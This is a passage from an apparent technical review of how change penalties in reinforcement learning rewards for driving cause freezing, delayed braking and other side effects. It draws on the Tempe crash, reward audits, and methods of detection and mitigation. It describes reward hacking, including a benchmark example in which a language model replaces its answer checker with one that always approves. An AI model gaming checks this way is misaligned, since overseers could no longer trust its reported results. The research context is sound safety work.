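When the weights are random, each simulated car draws its own weights at the start of an episode and observes them, so a single policy learns many driving styles. Users can then pick a style after training by setting the weights. Sisask and colleagues tested their policy with every weight at its maximum. Rowe and colleagues chose a "careful driver" setting, which also puts the comfort weight at its maximum.

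Unlike a squared penalty, the two published comfort formulas subtract a fixed amount for every step above the threshold, however far above it the car goes, and this difference matters in emergencies. In the Tartu system, a car can brake at 1.33, 2.67 or 4 m/s², and only braking at 4 m/s² is penalized. Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes 35 steps and incurs a total penalty of at most 0.35, while a collision at 50 km/h incurs a penalty of 2.4 at the maximum weight. In the system that Rowe and colleagues built, a two-second emergency stop is penalized by at most about 0.7 and a collision at 50 km/h by 4.4. With these weights, neither reward gives a car an incentive to hit something when it could brake.

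Because the weights are random, some cars can lose less by crashing than by braking hard. With a collision weight of 0.1, a Tartu car loses 0.24 in the same crash, but hard braking could lose it 0.35. Sisask and colleagues wanted some reckless drivers in the traffic to make the policy more robust. In 49% of collisions, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1. The researchers checked how behaviour varied with the weights for collisions, lane position and leaving the road, but not with the comfort weight.

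The other studies don't isolate the effect of a comfort penalty either. The ablations by Rowe and colleagues, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, concern the training method and the adaptation to real camera images. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing styles of traffic. One policy, trained with ten random reward weights, controlled the traffic in aggressive, normal and cautious styles. In highly interactive scenes, all five planners under test scored lower among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. A planner trained only to reach its goal without colliding or leaving the road scored 58.4 among aggressive drivers and 44.3 among cautious ones. Cautious cars may have blocked its way, but the styles differed in several weights, so the comparison does not show what a comfort penalty contributed.

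Both systems with published comfort formulas produced cars that got stuck. The Tartu policy got stuck in 17% of its test scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle, met oncoming traffic and stopped, and neither driver gave way. At other times it stopped halfway round a tight bend with room to continue. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such bends were unlike the roads the policy had trained on. The comfort penalty is an unlikely cause, because a stationary car can pull away at 2.67 m/s² without being penalized.

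Rowe and colleagues' image-based policy also yielded to aggressive drivers and often got stuck. In the hardest test scenes it scored 21.6, while a similar policy that imitated human driving scored 32.5. But its average speed at impact was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation policy, so some of its hesitation may have been useful caution.

The comfort penalty also did not guarantee a comfortable ride. In the first stage of a benchmark built on real driving data, the self-play policy scored 49.8 for how smoothly each plan follows from the previous one, while the imitator scored 73.3. The image-based policy had learned from the penalised policy instead of directly from the reward, which may have made it less smooth.

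The same reward includes a time penalty that Rowe and colleagues describe as discouraging stalling, but their formula applies it only while the car is moving or accelerating, so as written it favors standing still. This error should make no practical difference at the chosen settings, because another term gives a hundred times as much reward for moving along the lane. With a heavier time penalty, the cars could have learned not to move.

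### The Tempe crash

The evidence on learned driving policies like these has so far come from simulators. Sisask and colleagues judge their own policy's collision rate too high for real roads. The clearest case of suppressed braking on a real road is older and involves a different kind of software.

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not foresee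 that she would cross in front of the car.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered that she was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake. Uber's engineers had set limits of 7 m/s² on deceleration and 5 m/s³ on jerk, and the software treated any situation that required more as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second so that the system could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to soften an impact.

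Uber added the delay because its developmental software raised false alarms, and engineers feared the car would make needless extreme manoeuvres. Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The design therefore relied on the operator, who was looking at her phone. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (17 m/s).

A simplified calculation separates the effects of the delay and the jerk limit. Suppose a car travels at 19 m/s, roughly the speed of the Uber car, and reaches a pedestrian in 1.2 seconds unless it brakes. The table gives its speed at impact.

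| Braking begins | Deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ | Deceleration of 7 m/s² at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds before expected impact | 14.8 m/s | 6.5 m/s |
| 0.2 seconds before expected impact | 18.9 m/s | 17.5 m/s |

No real car reaches full braking instantly, so the last column is a lower bound. Even so, removing the delay alone would have helped much less than removing the delay and the jerk limit together. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a braking deceleration of 7 m/s², which is more time than this car had left.

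The Safety Board gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the one-second braking delay and allowed the car to brake to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent.

Uber's engineers wrote this logic by hand rather than training it with reinforcement learning. The crash therefore shows that suppressing abrupt changes can be dangerous, but not how a reinforcement learning agent would behave under a change penalty. Such an agent is trained to trade off the penalty for a jolt against the penalty for a collision, so it learns to brake hard if the collision penalty is large enough. Uber's rule made no such comparison. An agent that predicted danger would also have a reason to slow down early, when it could brake gently. It would still have needed to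 recognise that Herzberg was crossing, which Uber's software failed to do for more than four seconds.

No later road death is widely known to have resulted from a deliberate delay of this kind. Regulators have since had to deal with the needless hard braking that Uber was trying to avoid. In December 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into robotaxis made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after reports that they braked too hard and were hit from behind. Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 to update their software. Needless hard braking is thus dangerous as well as uncomfortable, and a designer who removes every restraint on it puts the drivers behind at risk.

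## How to detect a side effect

In several of the driving studies, researchers found a fault in the reward only after they had trained a policy and watched it drive. A designer can find some faults before training by imagining a few drives and calculating the return of each. Other side effects depend on what the agent learns, so the designer has to test trained policies to find them.

### Eight checks on the reward

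Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for driving rewards, most of which apply to any task. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last four is a warning that there may be one. The table's last column gives invented examples for change penalties. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

| Check | What to look for | Example with a change penalty |
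|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A term prescribes how to behave instead of measuring an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same | A fee for every lane change |
| Preference comparison | The reward ranks two trajectories in the opposite order to people | A crash loses less than hard braking |
| Indifference points | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse | The agent risks a crash to avoid braking |
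| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour that raises their return | The agent stops after one action, before the penalty applies |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | Smoothness counts but lateness does not |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | One swerve incurs penalties on steering change and on sideways acceleration |
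| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until agents behave well | The weight suits only one algorithm or length of training |
| Incomplete specification | A paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length | A paper gives λ but not the number of decisions per second |

The first and fifth checks can conflict. Passengers dislike jolts, so a driving reward that ignores acceleration and jerk omits an attribute they care about. But a penalty for lane changes is reward shaping, as noted earlier. A designer therefore can't apply the first check until they have decided what each change penalty represents.

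### What the audit found

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Thirteen of the 19 used reward shaping, and one of those penalised lane changes.

Nine of the ten rewards could be used to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher return. In the original reward for the CARLA simulator, for example, a car earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses about 2 in a crash that carries it out of its lane. The researchers estimate that driving half a kilometre and then crashing earns 501, while staying parked earns 0.

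For a finer test, take a crash A, a parked car B and a successful drive C, with returns G(A), G(B) and G(C). The indifference point is the chance of success p at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Under all nine rewards, driving scored higher than parking even at crash rates above a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest reward, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, had an indifference point of 0.96 on a 40-metre route, so this held even at one crash per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the teenagers' estimated rate. One of the other rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

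These results concern whole rewards, and change penalties contributed little to them. LeTS-Drive's reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step with non-zero acceleration, but a successful drive loses only 1.8 to it, out of 31.4 in total. Without that penalty, the same calculation gives a limit of one crash per 1.00 km instead of 1.02. The lane-change penalty that the audit classed as shaping is also small, at 0.01, which is what a car loses by driving 1% below its desired speed for one two-second decision. That penalty could make a car stay behind a slower one only if the difference in speed were tiny or the delay very short.

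The comparison between crashing and parking also fails to detect freezing. A change penalty lowers the return of every drive but not a parked car's, so a heavier penalty makes the comparison easier to pass, even if the agent never sets off. A designer should also check that a successful drive has a higher return than staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Since discounting alone can make freezing optimal, the designer should repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training.

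One objection to the audit is that a heavy crash penalty could teach an agent to stay parked early in training. Knox and colleagues accept this but think the training method should address it. Their audit also gives a reason to distrust published penalty weights. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, which gives it more time to find a loophole that didn't appear in the trials.

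### A worked check on braking

Suppose a car brakes from 15 m/s at 5 m/s². It stops in 3 seconds, or 30 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the penalty is 0.001 times the squared acceleration at each step, braking costs

30 × 0.001 × 5² = 0.75

By the same reasoning as in the crossing example, an agent with a crash penalty of 10 accepts a crash risk of up to 0.75/10, or 7.5%, rather than brake. This reward passes the preference comparison because braking loses less than crashing, but few passengers would accept a risk that high. To make the car brake at a risk of 0.1%, the designer would need a crash penalty of at least 750 or a much smaller penalty on acceleration.

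The result depends on details that are easy to overlook. Each row below changes one detail of the example.

| Variation | Cost of braking | Accepted risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| The car notices the danger late and brakes at 8 m/s² | 1.20 | 12% |
| The car returns to 15 m/s afterwards at 2.5 m/s² | 1.13 | 11% |
| Steps last 0.05 seconds, with the same penalty per step | 1.50 | 15% |
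| γ = 0.99, and the crash would come after 30 steps | 0.65 | 8.8% |

In the last row, discounting shrinks the crash penalty more than the penalty for braking because the crash comes later. The calculation leaves out the task reward that the car loses by stopping. Including it would raise the accepted risk further. The calculation also assumes that the agent estimates the risk correctly, but an agent that rarely encountered pedestrians in training may not.

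### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

A single preference comparison gives a yes or a no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn many comparisons into a score between −1 and 1, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and a program checks which of each pair has the higher return. If P pairs agree, Q disagree and there are no ties, the score is

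(P − Q)/(P + Q)

Suppose a designer ranks a gentle stop first, then a hard stop, a near miss and a crash, which gives six pairs to compare. If a heavy jerk penalty makes the reward rank the near miss above the hard stop but the other five pairs match the designer's order, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A reward that only swaps the gentle stop and the hard stop also scores 0.67, although its error is much less dangerous. The score counts every pair equally, so the designer still has to look at which pairs are out of order.

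The coefficient seems to help people choose weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The method also assumes that the reward already includes the right terms, and it can't reveal a fault that doesn't appear in any of the trajectories in the set.

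### Recording each term separately

Once an agent is trained, the easiest test is to log each reward term separately. If the task reward falls as the change penalty shrinks, this suggests that the agent is giving up part of its task to avoid changes. But an agent that stops acting changes nothing and incurs no change penalty, so a designer who looks only for large penalties would conclude that it was harmless.

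MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a way round this. Their agents learn a separate estimate of future reward for each term and each possible action, and the weighted sum of these estimates guides the agent's choice. For the car behind the slow lorry, the estimates might look like this:

| Expected future reward | Stay behind | Overtake |
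|---|---|---|
| Progress | 20 | 28 |
| Lane-change penalty | 0 | −10 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

The car stays behind and its logged penalty is zero, but it would overtake if there were no penalty. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes charts that show the same information as a gain or loss for each type of reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues also define a term's influence, which is the distance between the actions that optimal policies choose with and without the term. A large term can have little influence if the agent receives about the same amount from it whatever it does. In practice they approximate influence from a small improvement to the current policy, because retraining without each term would take too long. The approximation is least reliable for a frozen agent, because the estimates for actions it never tries rest on little experience and assume that it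 will follow its current policy afterwards. If overtaking pays off only after several more steps that the agent wouldn't take, the estimates miss the benefit.

### Sweeping the penalty weight

A more direct test is to train agents at a range of penalty weights, starting from zero, and measure their behaviour as well as their return. If T is a policy's task return and C its total change before weighting, both discounted as in training, then its full return is

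G = T − λC

Two policies A and B earn the same total reward when the penalty weight is λ = (T_A − T_B)/(C_A − C_B), where T is a policy's task reward and C is the amount of change it makes. If overtaking gains 8 and takes two lane changes, while following gains nothing and takes none, the break-even weight is 4. A designer who tests weights of 1, 2 and 3 would see the agent overtake, but it could still stop overtaking completely at 5. It helps to estimate the break-even weights first and then test several weights around each one. Since Pan and colleagues found abrupt shifts in simulated traffic as neural networks grew, a designer should also repeat part of the sweep with a larger network.

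The sweep can also reveal failed learning. Suppose an agent trained at λ = 5 always follows the lorry, although overtaking would gain 30 before the penalty. The policy trained at λ = 0 overtakes, and we can score it with the λ = 5 penalty included. It earns 30 − 10 = 20, while the follower earns 0, so the follower has missed a better policy. If the policy trained at λ = 0 scores lower than the follower, the result is inconclusive. It may jitter so much that it incurs a heavy penalty, and a smoother policy that still overtakes might beat both.

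Another sign of failed learning is total change that rises with the weight. Let A be the best policy at λ₁ and B the best at a higher weight λ₂. Then

T_A − λ₁C_A ≥ T_B − λ₁C_B and T_B − λ₂C_B ≥ T_A − λ₂C_A

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C_A − C_B) ≥ 0, so C_B cannot exceed C_A. If the measured change clearly rises, at least one of the trained policies is not the best for its weight.

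A sweep needs several random seeds at every weight, so it takes a lot of compute. It also shows only what happens in the situations the designer tests. A weight that looks safe on an empty road may still make a car brake too late for a pedestrian.

### Editing an unwanted trajectory

After an agent has done something strange, Knox and colleagues suggest changing its recorded trajectory just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole.

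Suppose a car waits for 30 seconds behind a parked van while the next lane is clear. The reward function subtracts 0.1 for each second of delay and 2 for each lane change. The recorded trajectory, in which the car waits, scores −3. An edited trajectory, in which the car passes at once and returns to its lane, scores −4, so waiting earns more reward. With the lane-change penalty set to zero, the recorded trajectory still scores −3 but the edited one scores 0, so that penalty is the cause. If the van had stayed for 60 seconds and the car had still waited, the recorded trajectory would have scored −6, which is worse than the edited one's −4. The designer should then suspect the training or the agent's inability to tell how long the van would stay.

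The edited trajectory must be physically possible, and other road users might have reacted to it, so it is safer to run the edited actions in the simulator than to alter the log by hand. The test also depends on someone noticing the behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in published driving research, perhaps because trial and error had removed the obvious ones. They did find a subtle one, in which a racing car kept to the middle of the track, even where this was not the best line, because it was rewarded for doing so.

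### Changing the other agents

To find out whether an agent tracks another, a designer can replay the same scene with the other agent removed, reversed or moving at a different speed. The other agent should be where it cannot block the way, such as in the next lane. Suppose the task calls for 30 m/s, and the reward penalises squared differences from that speed with a weight of 1 and squared relative speed with a weight of λ. If the other car drives at u, the best speed is again a weighted average:

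v = (30 + λu)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, the agent drives at 25.5 m/s beside a car doing 24 m/s and at 34.5 m/s beside one doing 36 m/s. Its speed shifts from 30 m/s by three quarters of the gap between 30 m/s and the other car's speed, a fraction equal to λ/(1 + λ). Without the penalty, an agent with no other reason to respond stays at 30 m/s. If it were stuck behind a slower car, it would speed up when that car did, but only to 30 m/s.

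Researchers have tested driving software in a similar way, though the programs predicted traffic and were not reinforcement learning policies. For *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had five people mark every road user in each recorded scene that might influence the driver, on average 13% of those present. The researchers then deleted the rest. A perfect predictor would have given the same answer, but the error of the models they tested changed by 25% to 38%. They measured the size of the change in each scene because errors rose in some scenes and fell in others, and averaging these rises and falls would have hidden part of the effect. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) also adds random noise to the recorded movements to imitate faulty sensors.

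Deleting road users one at a time can miss a joint influence. As Roelofs and colleagues point out, if two pedestrians block a car, removing either one changes nothing. Even when a deletion changes the agent's behavior, the change penalty may not be the cause. An agent may follow a car because the car shows the road ahead is clear, or may behave oddly because it has never seen an empty road. Repeating the test on a policy trained without the penalty helps separate these causes.

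Testing a state-change penalty for side effects requires environments where the agent has a known incentive to behave in an unwanted way. Good examples are the Sushi environment, which can reveal interference, and the Vase environment, which can reveal offsetting.

### Staging rare events

Average return is a poor measure of how a policy handles emergencies, so a designer has to stage them. For example, a pedestrian could step out at distances from 60 m down to 15 m in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop if it reacts at once. If it hits a pedestrian who stepped out 20 m ahead, it braked too late or too gently. The designer should run the same events with a policy trained without the penalty. If that policy stops in time and the penalised one does not, the penalty is the likely cause, provided the result holds across several training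 runs.

A policy that passes every staged event may still fail sometimes. If it fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent trials in a row. The designer can also only stage emergencies they think of. A policy may fail a staged emergency simply because nothing like it occurred in training.

### Measuring and explaining recurring behaviour

Most methods for explaining trained agents cover either a single action or the whole policy. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes explaining a recurring behaviour, such as tailgating, by first expressing it as a number calculated from the policy's choices in a fixed set of situations. It measures tailgating as the average probability that a car close behind another does anything other than slow down, and jerkiness as the average squared difference between the actions a policy chooses in consecutive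 situations.

These measures need no new simulated drives, so they would be well suited to comparing many penalty weights. For the car behind the lorry, a designer could collect scenes with a slow vehicle ahead and a free left lane, then plot the average probability of moving left against the penalty weight λ. A sharp drop would show the weight at which the car stops overtaking.

Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing methods to explain a high or low value:

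- Data attribution would find the training experiences that pushed the measure up or down. It covers only one round of training at a time and misses effects on later rounds.
- Shapley values would divide the measure among the things the agent observes, such as the distance to the car ahead. Exact calculation is practical only for about 20 observed features or fewer.
- A counterfactual search would find the smallest change to the policy that brings the measure to a chosen level. Several equally small changes may exist.

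They have not implemented any of the three for this purpose, and none would directly identify the reward term responsible. Their driving example also has no change penalty. The car first learned to survive by slowing down and keeping right, then sped up and crashed more often because the reward for speed outweighed the extra crashes.

The choice of situations is another weakness, because a policy may behave strangely in scenes it would never reach by itself, and its choices there reveal little about how it drives. The tailgating measure also counts a car that pulls out to overtake, because the car isn't slowing down. A frozen agent gets a perfect score on the jerkiness measure, as it does on the smoothness score used for robots.

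### Detection benchmarks

Automatic detectors of reward hacking exist, but no well-known benchmark tests whether they can detect the side effects of change penalties. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) comes closest, with six detectors for video games, simulated robots and gridworlds. One detects when the training reward stops correlating with a separate measure of the true objective. Another looks for unusual sequences of actions.

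Experts labelled 2,156 episodes, of which about 21% contained hacking. The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. At those rates, 1,000 episodes would give about 174 correct alarms, 48 false alarms and 39 misses. The detectors need a well-defined true objective, and some learn what is normal from early training. If a heavy penalty has made the agent passive from the start, those detectors treat passivity as normal. The detector for unusual actions might also miss an agent that repeats the same action, because repetition is easy to predict.

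Newer benchmarks mostly concern language models. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven datasets, including one in which a model replaces the function that checks its answers with one that always approves them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in text games, so a program can check with certainty whether a model used one.

Planting a known fault to check the tests would work for change penalties too. A designer could raise the penalty weight λ until calculations show that freezing is optimal, train an agent at that weight, and see whether the planned tests detect the freezing. If they don't, passing the same tests at the intended weight is only weak evidence that the agent has no side effects.

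## How to avoid side effects

The simplest way to avoid a side effect is to reduce the penalty weight, but the jitter or damage that the penalty was meant to prevent may then return. Other remedies change what the penalty measures, when it applies or how training uses it. Each can cause a new problem, and researchers have tested few of them on change penalties. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

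### Changing what the penalty measures

A tolerance band makes small changes free. With a band of width δ, the penalty is

λ max(0, |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| − δ)

If the penalty ignores changes of up to δ = 1 per step, moving a command by ten units in ten equal steps incurs no penalty, while a single ten-unit jump incurs a penalty of 9λ. This band prevents freezing wherever the agent can do its task in small moves. But jitter smaller than δ also goes unpenalized, so a band suits a penalty for passenger comfort better than one that protects motors from rapid vibration. Two of the self-play driving systems use such a band for acceleration, though neither study compared it with an ordinary penalty.

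If the problem is jitter, the designer can penalise rapid oscillation more heavily relative to lasting changes. One option is to penalise the square of the command's second difference, aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂, which is zero while the command changes at a constant rate. Suppose the command either flips between −1 and 1 at every step or makes one lasting jump of 10. With penalty weight λ, the ordinary squared penalty is 4λ per flip and 100λ for the jump, which equals 25 flips. The second-difference penalty is 16λ per flip and 200λ for the jump, which equals 12.5 flips. This halves the jump's penalty relative to a flip but cannot remove it, because a sudden jump also contains high frequencies.

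A penalty on reversals does remove it. If cₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, the penalty is

λ max(0, −cₜcₜ₋₁)

Each flip is still penalized by 4λ, but the lasting jump is not penalized, so the agent can brake hard and keep braking. However, the agent can now avoid the penalty by holding each command for two steps before flipping it, which lets it keep oscillating at half the frequency. Preventing this requires checking for reversals over a longer window, and the agent's state must then contain all the actions in that window.

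Suspending the penalty in emergencies can reward the agent for creating them. The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s and receives a penalty of 0.001 times its squared acceleration at each step of 0.1 seconds. Braking gently for a red light at 2 m/s² takes 75 steps, for a total penalty of 0.30. If an alarm suspends the penalty whenever an obstacle is less than 30 m ahead, the car can avoid the penalty by waiting for the alarm and then braking hard, and the best policy does this at every red light.

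If an emergency alarm suspends the penalty on change, a car may learn to delay braking for a red light until the alarm sounds. A fixed penalty of 0.50 for each alarm would correct this by making the total penalty for braking early smaller than that for waiting. When a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the alarm sounds whatever the car does, so the fixed penalty gives the car no reason to avoid braking. The penalty on change can still be suspended only once the detector recognises an emergency. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software did so only 1.2 seconds before impact.

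A simpler way to prevent tracking and approach is to penalise the agent's own acceleration or steering instead of its position or bearing relative to another agent. If the agent must keep its distance, the reward can include a penalty for coming too close, without penalising harmless changes in distance. A penalty on acceleration or steering can still make a car stay behind a slow vehicle or refuse to yield. For state-change penalties, the stepwise baseline similarly removes the reward for preventing changes that others cause.

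### Learning the task first

Ramping trains the agent on the task alone and then raises the penalty weight. It addresses learning failures in which an agent stops moving before it discovers that movement can lead to reward. Ramping doesn't change the final reward function, so it cannot help if freezing is optimal under that function.

Freitag and colleagues start the ramp when the task reward stops improving. The reward is then

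(1 − w) × task reward + w × other terms

and w rises from 0 to its target over 200,000 steps. Their algorithms learn from stored experience, so they save the two parts of each reward separately and recalculate the total as w changes. Old experience thus remains useful under the new reward.

The exact schedule made little difference. An instant switch worked about as well as a gradual one, though longer ramps did slightly better. Switching after 250,000 steps worked less well than switching later, because the agents had not learned enough of the task, but it still beat training on the full reward from the start.

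The large gain in the manipulation tasks described earlier came at a target of w = 0.25. At w = 0.75, success fell to nearly zero with or without the ramp. The formula helps explain the drop, because the other terms count w/(1 − w) times as much as the task. That ratio is 1/3 at w = 0.25 and 3 at w = 0.75. The experiment does not show whether giving up the task had become optimal or the agents still failed to learn it.

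A schedule that gradually changes the reward can introduce a fault, as happened in an experiment with a wheeled robot. The robot earned a bonus of 10 for reaching its goal. When the schedule shrank this bonus along with the rest of the task reward, one algorithm learned the task less well. Freitag and colleagues concluded that ignoring the goal had become the better policy, and they kept the bonus at full size after that.

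Other evidence is mixed. According to Freitag and colleagues, a 2025 study of automated lorries found a three-stage reward schedule largely ineffective. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that sudden reward changes can disrupt the agent's value estimates, encourage loopholes or leave it with a policy suited to an intermediate reward. The last problem occurred in the crowd agents that learned to rush in front of an obstacle and later struggled to unlearn the habit.

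A second learning program can adjust the weights in place of a fixed schedule. In *Reward Training Wheels*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained such a "teacher" for robots in tight spaces and on rough ground. In simulation, its weights improved navigation success by 2.35% and a measure of off-road mobility by 122.62% over expert-designed weights. The method covers auxiliary rewards in general, so these gains are weak evidence about change penalties.

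A designer who uses a ramp should keep training for some time at the final weight. A policy that learned to move during the first phase may keep moving for a while even though standing still now earns more, so a short test would miss the eventual freeze.

### Limiting actions directly

A designer can also leave the reward alone and restrict the commands that reach the machine. If uₜ is the agent's output and aₜ is the command that the machine carries out, three common methods are:

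- A rate limit moves aₜ towards uₜ by at most δ per step.
- A low-pass filter sets aₜ = αaₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)uₜ, with α between 0 and 1, so the command covers only part of the distance at each step.
- Incremental actions set aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + uₜ, so the agent chooses the change instead of the command.

None of these penalizes change. An agent that avoided a switch worth 8 because the penalty was 10 will now make the switch, so this kind of freezing disappears. Delay remains, however, because the machine cannot carry out a sudden command immediately. The table shows the stopping distance of a car that travels at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s².

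| How the braking builds up | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| At once | 14.1 m |
| Rate limit of 20 m/s³ | 17.0 m |
| Filter that covers 63% of a change in half a second | 20.6 m |
| Rate limit of 5 m/s³ | 25.2 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car stops in time in the first two cases but not in the last two. Under a change penalty, the designer can make hard braking worthwhile by raising the crash penalty, but no crash penalty can make a car brake faster than a hard limit allows. An agent that trains with the limit can learn to brake earlier for dangers it can foresee, but this doesn't help with a pedestrian who appears without warning.

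A one-sided limit avoids much of the delay. The car may apply its brakes at any rate but must release them slowly. This prevents large, rapid jitter because the car has to release the brakes before it can apply them again. The drawback is that the car keeps braking for longer after a false alarm. With a release limit of 5 m/s³, it needs 1.6 seconds to release the brakes fully from full braking, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

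Incremental actions also affect exploration. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 stays at that level when added to a direct command, but it accumulates when added to increments, giving the command a standard deviation of 1.0 after 100 independent steps. The agent explores more smoothly and more widely, but it may drift to extreme commands. Penalising the size of the increments would bring back the ordinary action-change penalty, with all its side effects.

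De Cooman and colleagues mention filters and incremental control as remedies that suit simple environments but become cumbersome in realistic ones. They did not test either. They compared a reward penalty with a smoothing regulariser in simulated driving on a busy highway, and both made the steering and speed commands smoother. Driving performance fell as the reward penalty grew, but stayed roughly the same across the regulariser weights they tried. The regulariser took effect only after a third of the training, so its timing may also have helped.

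### Limiting change instead of pricing it

Designers often know how much change they can accept but not what price will achieve it. A constrained decision process lets them state the amount. Let J_R(π) be the expected task return of policy π, J_C(π) its expected total change, and d the largest acceptable amount of change. The problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A standard way to solve it uses the Lagrangian, which combines the two quantities:

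L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The agent adjusts π to increase L, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ to decrease it. If Ĉ is the change measured in recent episodes and η is a small step size, the multiplier update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Suppose the limit d is four changes per episode and the step size η is 0.1. If an agent averages six changes per episode, the penalty weight λ rises by 0.2. When the average drops below four, λ falls, and it reaches zero if the agent stays within the limit even without a penalty. The agent then loses no reward for the changes it makes, whereas a fixed penalty would continue to reduce its reward.

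For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent faces an ordinary change penalty with weight λ. The constraint therefore does not rule out side effects. In the earlier example, overtaking gains 8 and takes two lane changes, so the break-even weight is 4. Suppose the limit is an average of one lane change. When λ is below 4, the agent always overtakes and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 4, the agent always stays behind the other car, so λ falls. The best solution is to overtake half the time, but training may swing between the two behaviors without settling on it.

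A limit on average change can allow rare emergency actions. An emergency stop that adds 100 units of change once in 1,000 episodes raises the average change per episode by only 0.1. But the agent loses 100 times the multiplier λ in that one episode, so a high λ can suppress the stop just as a fixed penalty would.

A limit that is too strict also causes problems. An agent can always satisfy a limit on action change by repeating one action forever. If the task requires more change than the limit allows, λ rises until the agent gives up some or all of the task. A limit on changes to the surroundings may be impossible to satisfy, because other agents cause changes too. If they cause at least 3 units of change and the limit is 2, then Ĉ − d is never below 1 and λ grows without bound. The task reward eventually has almost no influence, and the agent does whatever reduces change, which may include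 stopping the other agents. An upper bound on λ prevents this growth but allows the agent to break the limit. If λ stays at its upper bound, that is a sign that the limit may be impossible to satisfy.

De Cooman and colleagues tested an approximate version of this method with their regulariser. They multiplied its weight by a factor above 1 when the measured roughness exceeded an upper threshold, and by a factor below 1 when it fell under a lower one. They aimed to halve the roughness of ordinary policies in ten standard control tasks, and judged that they succeeded in at least six. The method worked worst where oscillation came and went during training, because the weight fell during each smooth period before the oscillation returned. They left a comparison with proper Lagrangian methods to future work.

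On the simulated highway described earlier, limiting lane changes worked better than penalizing them, although that method enforced the limit by blocking forbidden actions rather than by using a multiplier. *Correlated Proxies* argues, however, that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing limits and weights. Freitag and colleagues add that smoothness often has no natural threshold. Where one exists, such as a motor's temperature limit or a traffic rule, a constraint has a clear advantage over a penalty.

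### Treating the reward as uncertain

All the remedies so far require the designer to know where the penalty might go wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind during training, so in other environments the agent should be unsure what the designer wants.

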